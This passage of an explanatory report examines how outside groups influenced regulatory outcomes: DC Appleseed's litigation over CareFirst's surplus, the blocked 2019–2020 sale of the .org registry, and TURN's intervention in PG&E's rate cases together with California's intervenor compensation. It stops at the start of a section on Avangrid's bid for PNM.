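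DC Appleseed's staff in 2004 included its executive director, Walter Smith, a staff attorney, a fundraiser and a project director who covered both HIV/AIDS and lead in drinking water. Most of its legal capacity on CareFirst came from lawyers at two firms, Covington & Burling and Harkins Cunningham, who worked pro bono. In a draft report, DC Appleseed (2004) valued their work up to then at well over $2 million and thanked a coalition called CareFirst Watch for its input. Academics at George Washington University, working with colleagues at Georgetown, wrote an expert report for DC Appleseed, *Analysis of CareFirst's Performance as a Charitable Not-for-Profit Health Insurance Company* (Rosenbaum, Kamoie and colleagues).

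Volunteer law firms gave DC Appleseed continuity as well as free hours. Richard Herzog of Harkins Cunningham, thanked in the 2004 draft, was still on the group's appeal brief in 2019. But a group that relies on volunteers needs a firm willing to oppose a large local company and with no client on the other side. It may also have to pay for other experts. DC Appleseed later asked the District's insurance department to reimburse its actuaries' fees, and CareFirst opposed the request.

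### From a report to a statute

Congress chartered CareFirst's D.C. plan in 1939 as a "charitable and benevolent institution". Like any insurer, the plan had to keep a surplus, money held in reserve for bad years. In 2004, DC Appleseed argued that the plan was obliged to do more for public health and could afford to spend 2% to 3% of its annual premiums, or $41 million to $61 million, on it while keeping a high surplus and competitive prices.

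The District's attorney general agreed in 2005 that the plan had a charitable obligation, but said its board could choose how to meet it. The insurance commissioner held a hearing and concluded that the plan should do more, though he called the group's figure "unsound and potentially dangerous". Neither official ordered the plan to spend anything. The District sued the plan in 2008 and dropped the case when its Council passed the Medical Insurance Empowerment Amendment Act, which took effect in March 2009.

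The act requires such insurers to spend on community health "to the maximum feasible extent consistent with financial soundness and efficiency". That spending can include lower premiums. The commissioner must review the D.C. plan's surplus regularly and, if it is excessive, order the company to submit a plan for spending the District's share.

In the first review, CareFirst and DC Appleseed disagreed about how much surplus the D.C. plan needed. Regulators divide an insurer's surplus by a baseline figure that reflects the insurer's size and risks. An insurer whose ratio falls below 200% has to give the regulator a recovery plan, and a Blue Cross plan can also lose its brand. CareFirst's actuaries thought the D.C. plan should aim for 750% to 1,050%, while DC Appleseed's actuary proposed 400% to 525%. The commissioner found the DC Appleseed actuary's method unclear and the data inadequate, and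 in October 2010 she settled on 850%. The plan's 2008 surplus of $687 million came to 845%, so the plan owed nothing.

### Why DC Appleseed could appeal

Most outsiders cannot appeal a regulator's decision. Here, however, the statute required a hearing before the commissioner could find a surplus excessive, and District law lets anyone "adversely affected or aggrieved" by a decision in such a case seek review in the D.C. Court of Appeals. CareFirst's D.C. plan argued that DC Appleseed lacked standing because it had suffered no injury. In *D.C. Appleseed Center for Law and Justice, Inc. v. District of Columbia* (2012), the court found that DC Appleseed had standing on two grounds.

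DC Appleseed bought its employees' health insurance from CareFirst, just as Consumers Union had bought its own from Empire. CareFirst had told the commissioner that any excess surplus would mean it had overcharged its subscribers and owed them refunds. Its chief executive had added that the surplus came mainly from individuals and small groups. The court accepted these statements and concluded that DC Appleseed, as a small employer, would probably get money back if it won.

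The court also found an injury to the group's work. The group's 2004 report had prompted the statute, and the group had helped to write the text, so the judges held that a wrong reading of it would undo years of specific work. Neither the group's concern about health care nor its spending on the lawsuit would have been enough. The judges ruled on this ground too because later evidence might show that the surplus did not affect the group's premiums. Few organisations could repeat the argument about its work, because helping to bring about a statute is much harder than buying an insurance policy.

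DC Appleseed also won on the main issue. The commissioner had asked whether the surplus was larger than the plan needed for safety, without also considering the plan's duty to spend as much on community health as it could while staying financially sound. The court told her department to weigh both and to explain its reasoning better. The court refused the group's request for an immediate review of the 2009 and 2010 surpluses.

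### Two orders and another appeal

The department then reviewed the surplus for 2011. In December 2014 the commissioner found that the plan needed $696 million, or 721% of the baseline, and held $964 million. He attributed 21% of the $268 million excess, about $56 million, to the District.

CareFirst's D.C. plan replied that it owed the District nothing and had already done more for community health than the order required, and it submitted no spending plan. At one point the department proposed a settlement that would spread contributions over ten years, according to the DC Fiscal Policy Institute's *Local Insurer Still Has an Obligation to Invest $56 Million*. In August 2016 a new commissioner ordered the company to pay $51.3 million to subscribers, as MSDC's *DC Orders CareFirst to Issue Rebates with $51 Million Surplus* (2016) records. Both sides appealed.

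By then other governments had intervened. In 2015 Congress amended the plan's charter so that no jurisdiction could make it reduce its surplus unless the District, Maryland and Virginia all agreed. The change applied only to years after 2011, so the surplus already in dispute was the last one the District could order reduced on its own. Maryland and Virginia also passed laws forbidding the company to obey the District's orders without their approval and, at the company's request, issued administrative orders to the same effect.

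The second ruling, *DC Appleseed Center for Law and Justice, Inc. v. District of Columbia* (2019), was mixed. The court upheld the commissioner's margin of safety, a 95% chance of staying above the 200% danger line for three years. DC Appleseed had wanted no more than 90%, and the company 98%. The court agreed with the company that the District had to do more than consult Maryland and Virginia. It agreed with DC Appleseed that the commissioner had ignored an objection to how the actuaries modelled investment losses. It also found that he had not properly justified the District's 21% share. The court sent the case back to the department again, with no payment made.

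According to a filing by DC Appleseed (2020), the group asked the department to move quickly in November 2019 and again in May 2020, when the company objected. In June 2020 the group petitioned the Court of Appeals to order the department to act. The dispute ended in a settlement in late 2021. By DC Appleseed's account, the settlement provided $95 million for community health programmes, to be invested through three local nonprofits.

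### What the persistence achieved, and what it cost

DC Appleseed has a strong claim to have caused the 2009 statute. The D.C. Court of Appeals, which had no reason to exaggerate the group's role, wrote that the group's report "sparked" the law. But the group had allies in Council member Mary Cheh, who wrote the legislation, and the attorney general, who had taken the company to court.

The effect of the 2012 appeal is harder to measure, because the commissioner had already scheduled another review for that year. If her successor had kept the 850% standard, the 2011 surplus would still have been about $143 million too high, and a 21% share of that excess would have been about $30 million. Under the 721% standard, the share was $56 million. The appeal probably accounts for some of the difference, because the court had told the department to consider the duty to spend on community health, and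 the 2014 order rejected a larger safety margin partly on the basis of that duty.

Credit for the settlement is disputed. Mayor Muriel Bowser announced it, and a column on DC Appleseed's website criticizes the official press release for presenting it as the executive's work alone, while acknowledging that Bowser "helped seal the deal". But another opinion piece on the site, *Thanks to a tiny nonprofit, CareFirst will live up to its obligations*, says the District's government had sided with CareFirst in both appeals. Without a private party willing to keep litigating, the company would have had much less reason to settle.

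The $95 million was nearly twice the 2016 order, but it equaled only about two years of the spending that DC Appleseed, in a 2004 report, had said the company could afford. It came 17 years after that report. The volunteer lawyers had donated more than $2 million worth of work before the group had a statute to enforce, and they then handled two appeals and several rounds of hearings. The victory is also hard to repeat, because the District cannot order the company to spend any surplus from after 2011 unless Maryland and Virginia agree.

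## The .org registry, 2019 to 2020: a sale stopped after a letter from an attorney general

Every web address ending in .org is recorded in one master list. An organisation called the registry keeps the list and charges retailers, called registrars, a wholesale price for each name. The registrars then sell the names to the public. By 2020 the list had more than 10.5 million names, including those of the Red Cross and Doctors Without Borders.

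The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit, coordinates the internet's naming system and decides who runs each registry. In 2002 it held a competition for .org and chose the Internet Society, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet. The society set up a Pennsylvania nonprofit, Public Interest Registry (PIR), to run the registry. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) reports that PIR had revenue of nearly $95 million in 2018, of which over $48 million went to the Internet Society.

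On 13 November 2019 the Internet Society announced that it was selling PIR to Ethos Capital, a newly formed investment firm. According to Carter, in *ISOC's sale of .org*, the price was $1.135 billion, which the society planned to invest as an endowment. PIR would become a for-profit company and take on $360 million of debt to help pay for the acquisition.

### A private body with a veto

ICANN is a private organization, and its power over the sale came from its contract with PIR. PIR had agreed to get ICANN's written approval before any change of control, and ICANN had agreed not to withhold that approval unreasonably. Outside groups could not intervene, call witnesses or demand documents.

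They had also just lost an argument with ICANN. Earlier in 2019, ICANN had renewed PIR's contract and removed a 10% cap on annual price rises. California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, later cited a count of more than 3,000 public comments against the change and six in favor. The new contract also let the registry suspend domain names over alleged illegal activity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had objected to it for six months before the sale became public.

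### From the announcement to the refusal

On 22 November, EFF, NTEN (a nonprofit technology association) and 25 other organisations asked the Internet Society in a letter (EFF, 2019) to stop the sale. The signatories included the Girl Scouts, the YMCA and the Wikimedia Foundation. The society's chief executive, Andrew Sullivan, refused. A week later, the headline of his interview with The Register, *Internet Society CEO* (2019), included the words "nothing short of a court order will stop it".

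The campaign then turned to ICANN, which had already sent PIR a request for information on 9 December and would send two more in February and April. EFF's *Change in Control of the .ORG Registry* (2019), dated 17 December, thanked ICANN for the first request and urged it to withhold approval.

In mid-January 2020 six members of Congress and the National Association of State Charities Officials wrote to ICANN with their own concerns. Becerra's office sent ICANN 35 questions on 23 January, according to The NonProfit Times' *California AG Questioning The Sale of .ORG*. ICANN asked PIR to move the deadline for a decision to 20 April. PIR called that delay unreasonable and agreed only to the end of February, according to Digital Watch's *PIR asks ICANN to review.org sale until end of February*. Later extensions still moved the deadline to 20 April.

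Ethos used the time to make offers. When the companies announced the sale, they had promised a Stewardship Council and a fund for community projects. On 21 February they proposed to write commitments into PIR's contract. Under the 7 April version, PIR would limit price rises until June 2027, and the council could veto changes to PIR's policies on free expression and users' data.

ICANN's board planned to decide on the sale on 17 April. In a letter dated 15 April, Becerra urged the board to reject it. The board dropped the item from its agenda and extended the deadline to 4 May, as Domain Name Wire, a trade publication, reported. On 30 April the board refused consent.

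### Comparing the letters with ICANN's reasons

| Argument against the sale | Coalition's letter, November 2019 | Attorney general's letter, April 2020 | ICANN's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices could rise | Yes | In passing | Not a ground for refusal |
| The registry could silence nonprofits | Yes | No | Only indirectly |
| .org would lose a nonprofit operator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PIR would carry heavy debt | No | Yes | Yes |
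| The buyer was untried and its investors obscure | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| PIR could improve its services without a sale | No | Yes | Yes |
| The Stewardship Council would not be independent | No | No | Yes |
| Pennsylvania had not approved the conversion | No | No | Yes |

The coalition's two practical fears, higher fees and censorship, hardly appear among ICANN's reasons. ICANN worried instead that PIR might be unable to repay its debt, that Ethos had never run a registry, and that investors might drain the company of cash. These points are much closer to Becerra's *Proposed Ethos Capital Takeover of .ORG Registry Agreement* (2020). (The coalition could hardly have raised the debt in November, because the financing became clear only around the new year.)

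But ICANN had its own questions about the sale before the attorney general sent his letter. It had asked PIR and Ethos what PIR's finances would be after the sale, and one of his complaints was that they had not answered.

The campaigners may have influenced narrower points. EFF's *New Questions ICANN Should Ask Public Interest Registry* (January 2020) opens by asking which new services PIR had been unable to offer under its existing owner. Becerra asked much the same thing in April, and ICANN then found no evidence that PIR needed to become a for-profit company to pursue its plans. The question is fairly obvious, though, so all three could have thought of it separately.

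The Stewardship Council is better evidence of outside influence. The heads of EFF and NTEN had argued in the Nonprofit Times that the council could not be independent if PIR's board could veto its members. ICANN made the same objection, also citing the board's power over appointments, and noted that many people had raised it during the public notice period. Becerra did not mention the council in his letter, so on this point the outsiders seem to have influenced ICANN directly.

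### Which mattered most?

Becerra's letter certainly delayed the decision and probably changed it. Before the letter arrived, ICANN had been getting PIR to strengthen its commitments. It first responded that Becerra had not taken this recent work into account, which suggests that the board was not yet planning to refuse. Domain Name Wire thought ICANN was following its usual practice of winning a few concessions and then citing them to justify an approval. ICANN refused to approve the sale two weeks later. Late submissions came in on both sides in the meantime, but none from anyone with power over ICANN comparable to Becerra's. How the board would have voted on 17 April is not public.

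ICANN's own account gives the letter a smaller role. The board called it "one aspect of support" for refusing and wrote that it did not "alone determine or require this outcome". The board had a motive to say this, because the contract required it to show that its refusal was reasonable, and giving in to a threat would have looked like a weak reason. But a regulator's view of the public interest helped make a refusal look reasonable, and the board cited Becerra's closing promise to take "whatever action necessary" as support for its decision.

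In its review of 2020, EFF wrote that "all of the noise" from the campaign had caught the attorney general's attention, and it listed a rally outside ICANN's Los Angeles offices among the causes. The rally can't have been one, because it took place the day after his office sent its questions. The rest of the claim is plausible. More than 500 organisations had signed the coalition's letter by the end of 2019, and Becerra cited it in a footnote to his April letter, by which time 824 nonprofits supported it.

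The same footnote cites the members of Congress, the state charity officials, two United Nations experts and one of ICANN's own advisory committees. The concerns may have reached Becerra most directly through the charity officials, since his office does the same work as theirs. Gizmodo's *Sale of .org registry to private equity vampires* reported that ICANN's founding chief executive and chair had written to him as well. Domain investors, who buy and resell names, had also been complaining, and they had a financial interest in low prices. Their trade association, the Internet Commerce Association, sent ICANN its first letter of concern two days after the announcement, a week before the coalition wrote to anyone. According to Domain Name Wire, about half of the January questions were about the removal of the price cap, which people had been complaining about since before the sale.

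The coalition probably helped to bring Becerra in, though others did too, and this was probably its largest effect. It did more to make the sale a public controversy than to supply the arguments that ended it.

### Moving one authority to move another

Pennsylvania was PIR's home-state regulator, but Becerra had authority over ICANN because it is a California charity whose founding articles commit it to "the global public interest in the operational stability of the Internet". Domain Incite, another trade publication, reported that his office said it could fine ICANN or revoke its corporate registration. ICANN was not a party to the sale and had little to gain from fighting him over it.

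He also never had to persuade a judge, only a board that could stop the sale by withholding its signature. For the outside groups, a letter to the official who supervised the decision-maker was far cheaper than a lawsuit, which they would probably have lacked standing to bring. The route depends on finding a decision-maker that answers to someone else, and a supervisor willing to use that power. (Opponents of OpenAI's restructuring later appealed to the same California office, though there it supervised the company's nonprofit parent itself.)

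Some people who disliked the sale also disliked how it ended. Murphy (2020), in *“Dangerous precedent” as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*, reported that two commentators, Jonathan Zuck and Michele Neylon, worried that ICANN now answered to the attorney general. They feared that interest groups that lost an argument inside ICANN, where users, companies and governments from many countries make policy together, could lobby one state official to overturn the result. An opponent of the sale replied in *Preserving ICANN's Independence Through Bold Action, Not Inaction* (CircleID, 2020) that ICANN could best protect its independence by rejecting the sale on the merits, so that regulators had no reason to step in. That is good advice, but it doesn't really answer the worry, because the next attorney general to write might be wrong on the merits.

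### The case for selling

The Internet Society depended heavily on income from selling domain names, and demand for them might fall. One of its trustees, writing on CircleID (2020), doubted that the business would still be central to the internet in 10, 20 or 50 years. The main benefit of the endowment was that it would have removed this risk. The gain in yearly income would have been modest, because the society would have had to spend about 4.2% of the $1.135 billion each year to match the $48 million that PIR contributed in 2018.

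This also makes the case different from the early health insurance conversions, in which investors paid a charity far too little. The price for .org was large, and all of it was going to a nonprofit. It is less clear whether it was the best price available. Becerra asked why the society had not held a competitive sale, and Domain Name Wire said that the society could have got more money if it had not kept the sale secret.

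Sullivan (2020), in *Our Work to Make the Internet for Everyone Marches On*, wrote that the trustees would have been irresponsible to ignore such an offer, and that they accepted it unanimously. He defended the lack of consultation by arguing that a long public debate would have harmed PIR and its customers. The months of uncertainty had already been hard on its staff. He also accused ICANN of acting as a regulator and yielding to political pressure. Ethos argued that ICANN could consider only whether a transfer threatened the registry's security, stability and reliability. It also argued that the refusal would deter investment because nobody could predict what ICANN would approve.

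ICANN read its contract more broadly than Ethos did, as letting it weigh all the circumstances, including the public interest. Even on that reading, its assessment was one-sided, because the board counted the risks to .org's users but ruled the Internet Society's endowment out of scope. It therefore gave no weight to the main public benefit the sellers claimed for the deal. Its concern about debt was relevant even under Ethos's narrow test, since a registry that cannot pay its lenders may not be stable.

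### What has happened to .org since

ICANN allowed PIR to apply again if it first got approval in Pennsylvania for its conversion. The day after the refusal, Sullivan announced that PIR was not for sale.

The refusal also ended Ethos's promises, so PIR no longer had to accept a price cap or a Stewardship Council. Murphy warned that domain investors could soon face big increases, but Domain Name Wire's *org prices to increase on June 1* (2026) reports that PIR set its first wholesale price increase since 2016 for June 2026, from $9.93 to $11.00. Ethos's proposed cap would have allowed increases of 10% a year, enough to take the price to about $21 after eight years. Ethos might not have charged that much, but it would have had lenders and investors to pay.

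ICANN's board has closely examined at least one other registry deal. In December 2020 it considered Donuts' purchase of Afilias, both large registry companies. *ICANN could block Donuts from buying Afilias* (Murphy, 2020) called the board's review almost unprecedented.

The coalition did not win the protections it had wanted before the sale. ICANN rejected the buyer but left the 2019 contract in place, which had no price cap and let the registry suspend domain names over alleged illegal activity. At the end of 2020, EFF was still asking ICANN to reconsider the rules that allow such terms, and Access Now's *To #SaveDotOrg, we still need safeguards* made the same complaint in its title.

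## California utility rate cases: outsiders with full party rights and paid costs

When a California electricity company asks to raise its rates, groups that oppose the increase can demand documents and question witnesses. If they help the regulator reach its decision, the company usually has to pay for their work. The groups that opposed the .org sale had neither of these rights and had to find their own money.

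The company's request starts a proceeding called a rate case, which shows what outsiders achieve when the law gives them evidence and money. A rate case is not a restructuring, because nobody buys or sells the company, but state commissions use similar hearings to review utility takeovers, such as Avangrid's bid for PNM in New Mexico.

### From filing to order

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies about 16 million people in northern and central California, who cannot switch to another company's wires and pipes. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) therefore limits how much PG&E may collect from them, and every four years PG&E files a general rate case asking for a new amount. The CPUC's *Decision on Test Year 2023 General Rate Case* (2023) gives the standard formula:

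revenue = operating costs + depreciation + income taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is roughly what the company has spent on plant and equipment and not yet recovered through depreciation. The return on it pays lenders and shareholders, so a utility earns more when it builds more, provided the commission approves the spending. PG&E has to prove that its costs are reasonable, but an opponent who wants a different figure has to produce some evidence for it.

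PG&E filed its rate application for 2023 to 2026 in June 2021. More than 30 organisations became parties, including Microsoft, the retirees' organisation AARP and the California Farm Bureau. The parties also included The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a nonprofit consumer group based in Oakland, and the Public Advocates Office, a state office that represents customers before the commission.

Administrative law judges manage a rate case, and the five commissioners vote at the end. In discovery, the parties ask the company for data and documents. The judges in PG&E's case refused to limit discovery, but they refused to make PG&E give confidential cost data to two gas storage companies. The parties' experts then submitted written testimony, and the judges held 12 days of hearings on it in August and September 2022. About 159 people spoke at separate public sessions earlier that year, and almost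 every customer who spoke opposed the increase. The public also submitted more than 2,600 written comments.

Parties can settle some issues among themselves, but the commission may approve a settlement only if it is reasonable, lawful and in the public interest. They file briefs on everything else. A judge or commissioner then publishes a proposed decision, and any commissioner can offer an alternate. In this case, both versions came out in September 2023. According to PG&E, the proposed decision gave it $1.6 billion more for 2023 than for 2022, and the alternate gave it $1.1 billion more. The commissioners unanimously chose the alternate that November (CPUC, 2023). The order is about 900 pages long and came more than two years after the application, ten months into the period it covered.

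### What TURN asked for and what it got

Within a month of the filing, TURN used its rights as a party to make a peremptory challenge to the judge, which requires no proof of bias. The case had a new judge ten days later.

PG&E eventually asked for $15.8 billion for 2023, 29.5% more than the year before. TURN wanted the commission to cap spending growth at inflation. It first asked for an order requiring PG&E to submit an alternative budget that met the cap, but the commissioner in charge of the case refused. TURN argued for the cap again in its brief and lost, because the law entitles a utility to recover all its reasonable costs, even when they grow faster than inflation.

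The largest dispute was over PG&E's plan to bury power lines in areas at high risk of wildfire. Power lines had started several of California's worst fires. PG&E proposed burying about 200 miles of lines in June 2021, more than 3,000 in February 2022, and 2,000 for $5.9 billion in December 2022, after the hearings had ended. TURN called the plan a "moving target". The judges let the other parties file an extra round of briefs on the last version, which gave them about six weeks to respond.

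TURN proposed to bury only 200 miles of line and to put insulated wire, known as covered conductor, on another 1,800. PG&E calculated that its own plan would remove up to 20% of the wildfire risk in these areas between 2024 and 2026, and that TURN's would remove 18%. TURN used the two figures to argue that the extra billions would buy very little safety. PG&E replied that burying a line nearly eliminates the risk on that line, while covered conductor alone reduces it by about 62%.

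| Issue | PG&E's final request | TURN's proposal | Commission's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue for 2023, compared with 2022 | Up 29.5% | Growth limited to inflation | Up 10.7% |
| Lines to bury by 2026 | 2,000 miles | 200 miles | 1,230 miles |
| Lines to insulate by 2026 | 320 miles | 1,800 miles | 778 miles |
| Cost of both | $6.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Cost of insulating a mile | $1.6 million | $0.8 million | $1.26 million in 2023, then rising |
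| Wildfire costs the commission had not yet reviewed | Included | Excluded until reviewed | Excluded, about $951 million over four years |

In its order, the commission called TURN's wildfire plan the "most comprehensive alternative" before it. It described its own figure for the cost of insulating a mile of line as "a reasonable middle ground" between TURN's and PG&E's. It agreed with PG&E that crews should replace other ageing equipment while on site, and thought TURN's estimate left out too much of that work.

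In October 2022 TURN also settled one issue with PG&E and the Public Advocates Office, agreeing that PG&E would self-insure against wildfire claims of up to $1 billion a year. The settlement cut PG&E's request for 2023 by $307 million.

PG&E had asked to collect $18.3 billion more over the four years than it would have at the 2022 level. The commission cut that increase by $10 billion. Bills still rose sharply, by about $384 for an average household in 2024, Johnson reported in the San Francisco Chronicle.

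### How much of the cut was TURN's doing?

Only a small part of the $10 billion can clearly be credited to TURN. Utilities expect cuts and may ask for more than they need, and opponents may start low for the same reason. The difference between the request and the order therefore overstates what any one party achieved.

TURN had a powerful ally on burying lines in the state's Public Advocates Office. For 2023, PG&E wanted to spend almost $1 billion, TURN proposed $167 million and the office proposed $196 million. Without TURN, the commissioners would still have had a state office recommending about a fifth of what PG&E wanted, and they might have objected to the cost on their own. The office supported the final mix of 1,230 buried and 778 insulated miles in its press release, *CPUC Announces PG&E General Rate Case Decision* (2023). TURN probably had some effect because it had worked out a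 full four-year alternative, while the office gave figures only up to 2023.

The evidence of TURN's influence is much better for the $951 million of unreviewed wildfire costs. PG&E had recorded these costs in special accounts, which the commission is supposed to check before customers pay. In August 2023, long after the briefs were filed, TURN told the commission that PG&E had included the costs in its request too early, and asked to add evidence on the point. The judges ordered PG&E to answer, which it did on 18 August. The record closed the same day, and the commission removed the costs in its final order. TURN's request was specific, nobody else appears to have made it, and the result followed within months. But customers may not keep all the money, because PG&E can still collect whatever the commission later finds reasonable.

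PG&E's next general rate case, for 2027 to 2030, began in May 2025. PG&E described its request as its smallest increase in a decade, but TURN told CBS News that the request excluded at least 17 other pending increases. The rules may soon change, because the commission is revising its rate case plan, which it last updated comprehensively in 2007 (DiGangi, 2026, *California PUC to revise general rate case plan around transparency goals*).

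Party rights do not guarantee that the commission will agree. In November 2026 it approved another $456 million for PG&E. Writing for Consumer Watchdog, Court (2026) complained in *Newsom's CPUC Appointees Approve $456 Million PG&E Rate Hike* that questions about $2 billion in spending cuts remained unanswered. The governor appoints the commissioners, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra wrote the letter against the .org sale when he was attorney general. Canary Media's *Why are California regulators rubber-stamping utility rate hikes?* notes that he has promised to curb utility costs.

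### How California pays intervenors

DC Appleseed relied on donated legal work, but TURN can bill for its time. California law requires utilities to pay an intervenor's reasonable costs, including fees for lawyers and expert witnesses. This programme already existed in the 1980s.

To qualify, a group must be a "customer" under the statute, which can include groups that represent customers, such as TURN. It must also show that taking part without payment would cause it significant financial hardship. Early in the case, it files a notice of what it plans to do and an itemised estimate of what it expects to claim, as the CPUC explains in one of its award decisions.

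After the commission decides the case, the group files its claim and must show that it made a "substantial contribution". The group meets this test if the commission judges that it substantially assisted the commission, because the decision adopted at least part of one of the group's factual claims, legal arguments or specific recommendations. A group can therefore lose most of its arguments and still be eligible. A CPUC decision records that TURN made this point in one of its own claims.

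The utility pays these costs, and the law lets it recover the money from its customers. The CPUC says it can use a common fund instead if a proceeding affects many companies.

The commission publishes each award as a separate decision. The largest award in the table below comes from the CPUC's *Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2023). Decisions with the same title followed in March 2025, February 2026 and June 2026. The last row comes from *Decision Granting Compensation to Green Power Institute* (2026).

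| Date | Intervenor | Subject | Claimed | Awarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | TURN | Payments to customers with solar panels | $622,624 | $589,957 |
| March 2025 | TURN | A later decision in the PG&E rate case | $182,766 | $182,766 |
| February 2026 | TURN | The Diablo Canyon nuclear plant | $56,464 | $54,094 |
| June 2026 | TURN | A PG&E pilot project to replace gas with electricity | $133,692 | $133,692 |
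| September 2026 | Green Power Institute | Four commission resolutions | $212,935 | $105,600 |

The money can take years to arrive, although the statute calls for timely awards. Green Power Institute filed its claim in January 2024 and waited 32 months for about half what it had asked for. TURN's February 2026 award took less than six months, but in 2025 the commission was still proposing to pay TURN $212,520 for work on six decisions from 2020 to 2022. A group with no savings or other donors could not pay its lawyers and experts for that long, so the programme works best for established organisations.

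### Objections to the programme

Customers usually end up paying for the awards, and they already pay for a state office that does similar work. But if PG&E's 5.4 million electricity accounts had covered all of TURN's October 2023 award, each would have paid only about 11 cents. The commission also checks claims for duplication, and TURN has to explain how its work differed from other parties'.

Utilities have mostly fought over which work qualifies for payment. Southern California Edison went to court over about $256,000 for TURN's work in federal lawsuits that Edison and another utility had started (*Southern California Edison Co. v. Public Utilities Commission*). Intervenors have lost such disputes too. In 2008 a state appeals court upheld the commission's refusal to pay TURN for an unsuccessful court challenge to one of the commission's settlements (*Utility Reform Network v. PUC*).

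A dispute with AT&T matters more for restructurings. TURN and the Center for Accessible Technology had intervened in the commission's review of AT&T's plan to buy T-Mobile. After the companies dropped the deal, the commission dismissed its review as moot but awarded the two groups their costs. AT&T argued that they could not have contributed to a decision the commission never made. In 2016 an appeals court disagreed, holding that even a procedural recommendation could count. But it did not uphold the awards, and it later rejected them again, according to Downey Brand's *Court of Appeal Again Rejects CPUC Intervenor Compensation Award*. An intervenor that opposes a merger therefore risks not being paid if the companies drop the deal before the commission rules, even though that may be the result it wanted.

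Another weakness of the programme, which utilities have less reason to complain about, is that the commission decides whether its own critics get paid, and it pays for arguments it accepts. This could push intervenors towards modest proposals. In a programme review that began in 1997, the CPUC considered a looser test that would pay anyone who had contributed in good faith, but rejected it because it would be "meaningless" as a check on spending.

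The Environmental Defense Fund, which has itself claimed intervenor compensation, reviewed these programmes and found that they give commissions evidence that commissions might not otherwise receive. But it also found that financial barriers and complicated procedures still keep many poorer communities from taking part.

### What half a percentage point is worth

The commission sets a utility's allowed return in a separate proceeding, where TURN is also a party. A small change in that return can be worth far more than the cost of arguing about it.

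Suppose a utility has a rate base of $10 billion, and its shareholders have financed 52% of it, or $5.2 billion. The utility asks for a 10.5% return on the shareholders' part, and the commission allows 10%. Customers save 0.5% of $5.2 billion, which is $26 million a year. Customers also cover the income tax on the shareholders' profit, so with a combined tax rate of 28%, the full saving is about $36 million a year.

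An intervention might cost $400,000. Lowering the utility's return by less than a hundredth of a percentage point would save customers that much in one year, even ignoring tax. But if the utility has a million customers, each gains only $26 a year from the half-point cut, so no single customer has a reason to hire a lawyer. Compensation solves this by spreading the cost of one intervenor over everyone who benefits.

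The half-point cut in this example is slightly larger than some real cuts. Nikolewski reported in The San Diego Union-Tribune on a proposed decision to lower San Diego Gas & Electric's return on equity from 10.23% to 9.88%. The same 0.35-point cut would save the imaginary utility's customers $18 million a year before tax.

Cutting the allowed return initially shifts money from shareholders to customers. But if the commission sets the return too low, customers may not benefit in the long run, because investors may later demand a higher return or the company may build less than it should.

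### What consumer advocates achieve on average

One rate case cannot show whether advocates usually lower returns, because the commission might have made the same cut anyway. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) covers all 1,349 major rate reviews of US electric utilities between 1980 and 2007. It compares reviews in places and years with an official consumer advocate to reviews in those without one.

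They expected advocates to influence decisions by changing the evidence. A commission has to justify its decision from the record, so it cannot simply ignore a credible expert. In a 2006 Illinois case, the utility Commonwealth Edison asked for an 11% return on equity, and the commission's staff recommended 10.19%. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group created by the state legislature, hired an expert who used a different method and argued for a much lower return. The commission praised the expert's approach and allowed 10.045%, below its own staff's figure.

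States with advocates might also differ from other states in their politics or in other ways, so the study compared each state with itself over time and controlled for interest rates, fuel costs, party control and other factors. Utilities also choose when to ask for more money. If they avoid asking when they expect to do badly, advocates will look less effective than they are in the cases that do take place. To correct for this, the researchers first estimated how likely a review was in a given year, then adjusted the estimated effect on returns.

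They found that advocates lowered the allowed return on equity by 0.45 percentage points on average. For the average utility in 2007, which had $1.75 billion of equity, that reduction came to $7.9 million a year, or about $6 off each household's annual bill. A review was also 14 percentage points less likely in a state with an advocate in any given year.

Household bills fell by about another $42 a year because advocates shifted costs onto business customers. This estimate is weaker, since only three states created an advocate during the years it covers. If it is right, most of households' savings came from other customers rather than the utilities.

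The main doubt about the 0.45-point result is whether advocates caused it. A state may create an advocate while turning against its utilities for other reasons. *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* (Holburn and Bergh, 2006) found that political conditions influenced whether a state created one more than rising fuel costs did. To address this, Fremeth and colleagues used the presence of a state ombudsman, an official who handles complaints about government, to predict which states would have a consumer advocate. That raised the estimate to 0.83 points. An ombudsman takes no part in rate cases, but the pro-consumer politics that led a state to appoint one could also influence its utility commission directly. The lower estimate is probably safer, though it too may include some of the effect of politics.

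The study also measured only whether a state had an advocate, not what the advocate did in each case. Fremeth and colleagues could not estimate advocates' effect on how much utilities build, which was the main issue between TURN and PG&E. They also warned that the results may not apply where the rules differ. British regulators, for instance, do not necessarily have to address an advocate's claims in their decisions.

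Most of these advocates are publicly funded state offices, not small groups like TURN. By 2007, 33 states had set up such offices, and the governor or attorney general usually chose the head. In 2009 the average office had 10 to 15 staff and a budget of $1 million to $2 million. It had a legal right to see everything the utility filed, and it got its budget whether or not the commission agreed with it. The study is therefore good evidence for giving someone a permanent, funded role in a regulator's proceedings, but it cannot show how much a private group adds when a state office is already there.

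## Avangrid's bid for PNM in New Mexico, 2020 to 2023: one small group against a settlement

New Mexico reviews utility takeovers through hearings much like California's rate cases, with intervenors, discovery and cross-examination. In October 2020 Avangrid, which owned several utilities in the north-eastern United States, agreed to buy PNM Resources for $4.3 billion, or $8.3 billion including debt. Iberdrola, a Spanish energy company, owned most of Avangrid. PNM Resources owned a Texas utility and New Mexico's largest electric utility, Public Service Company of New Mexico (PNM), which had about 530,000 customers. Texas regulators approved the purchase. In New Mexico, the five elected members of the Public Regulation Commission had to decide whether to approve it.

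New Mexico law requires the commission's approval for such a merger and bars it from approving one that is inconsistent with the public interest (Bacon, 2024, *Public Service Company of New Mexico v. New Mexico Public Regulation Commission*). According to S&P Global, the commissioners had to approve the deal unless they found it unlawful or against the public interest. On paper, that test is more favourable to a buyer than Maryland's, under which Larsen had to refuse the CareFirst sale unless he found that it served the public. But Avangrid still needed a favourable vote to close the deal.

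### How most of the intervenors came to support the deal

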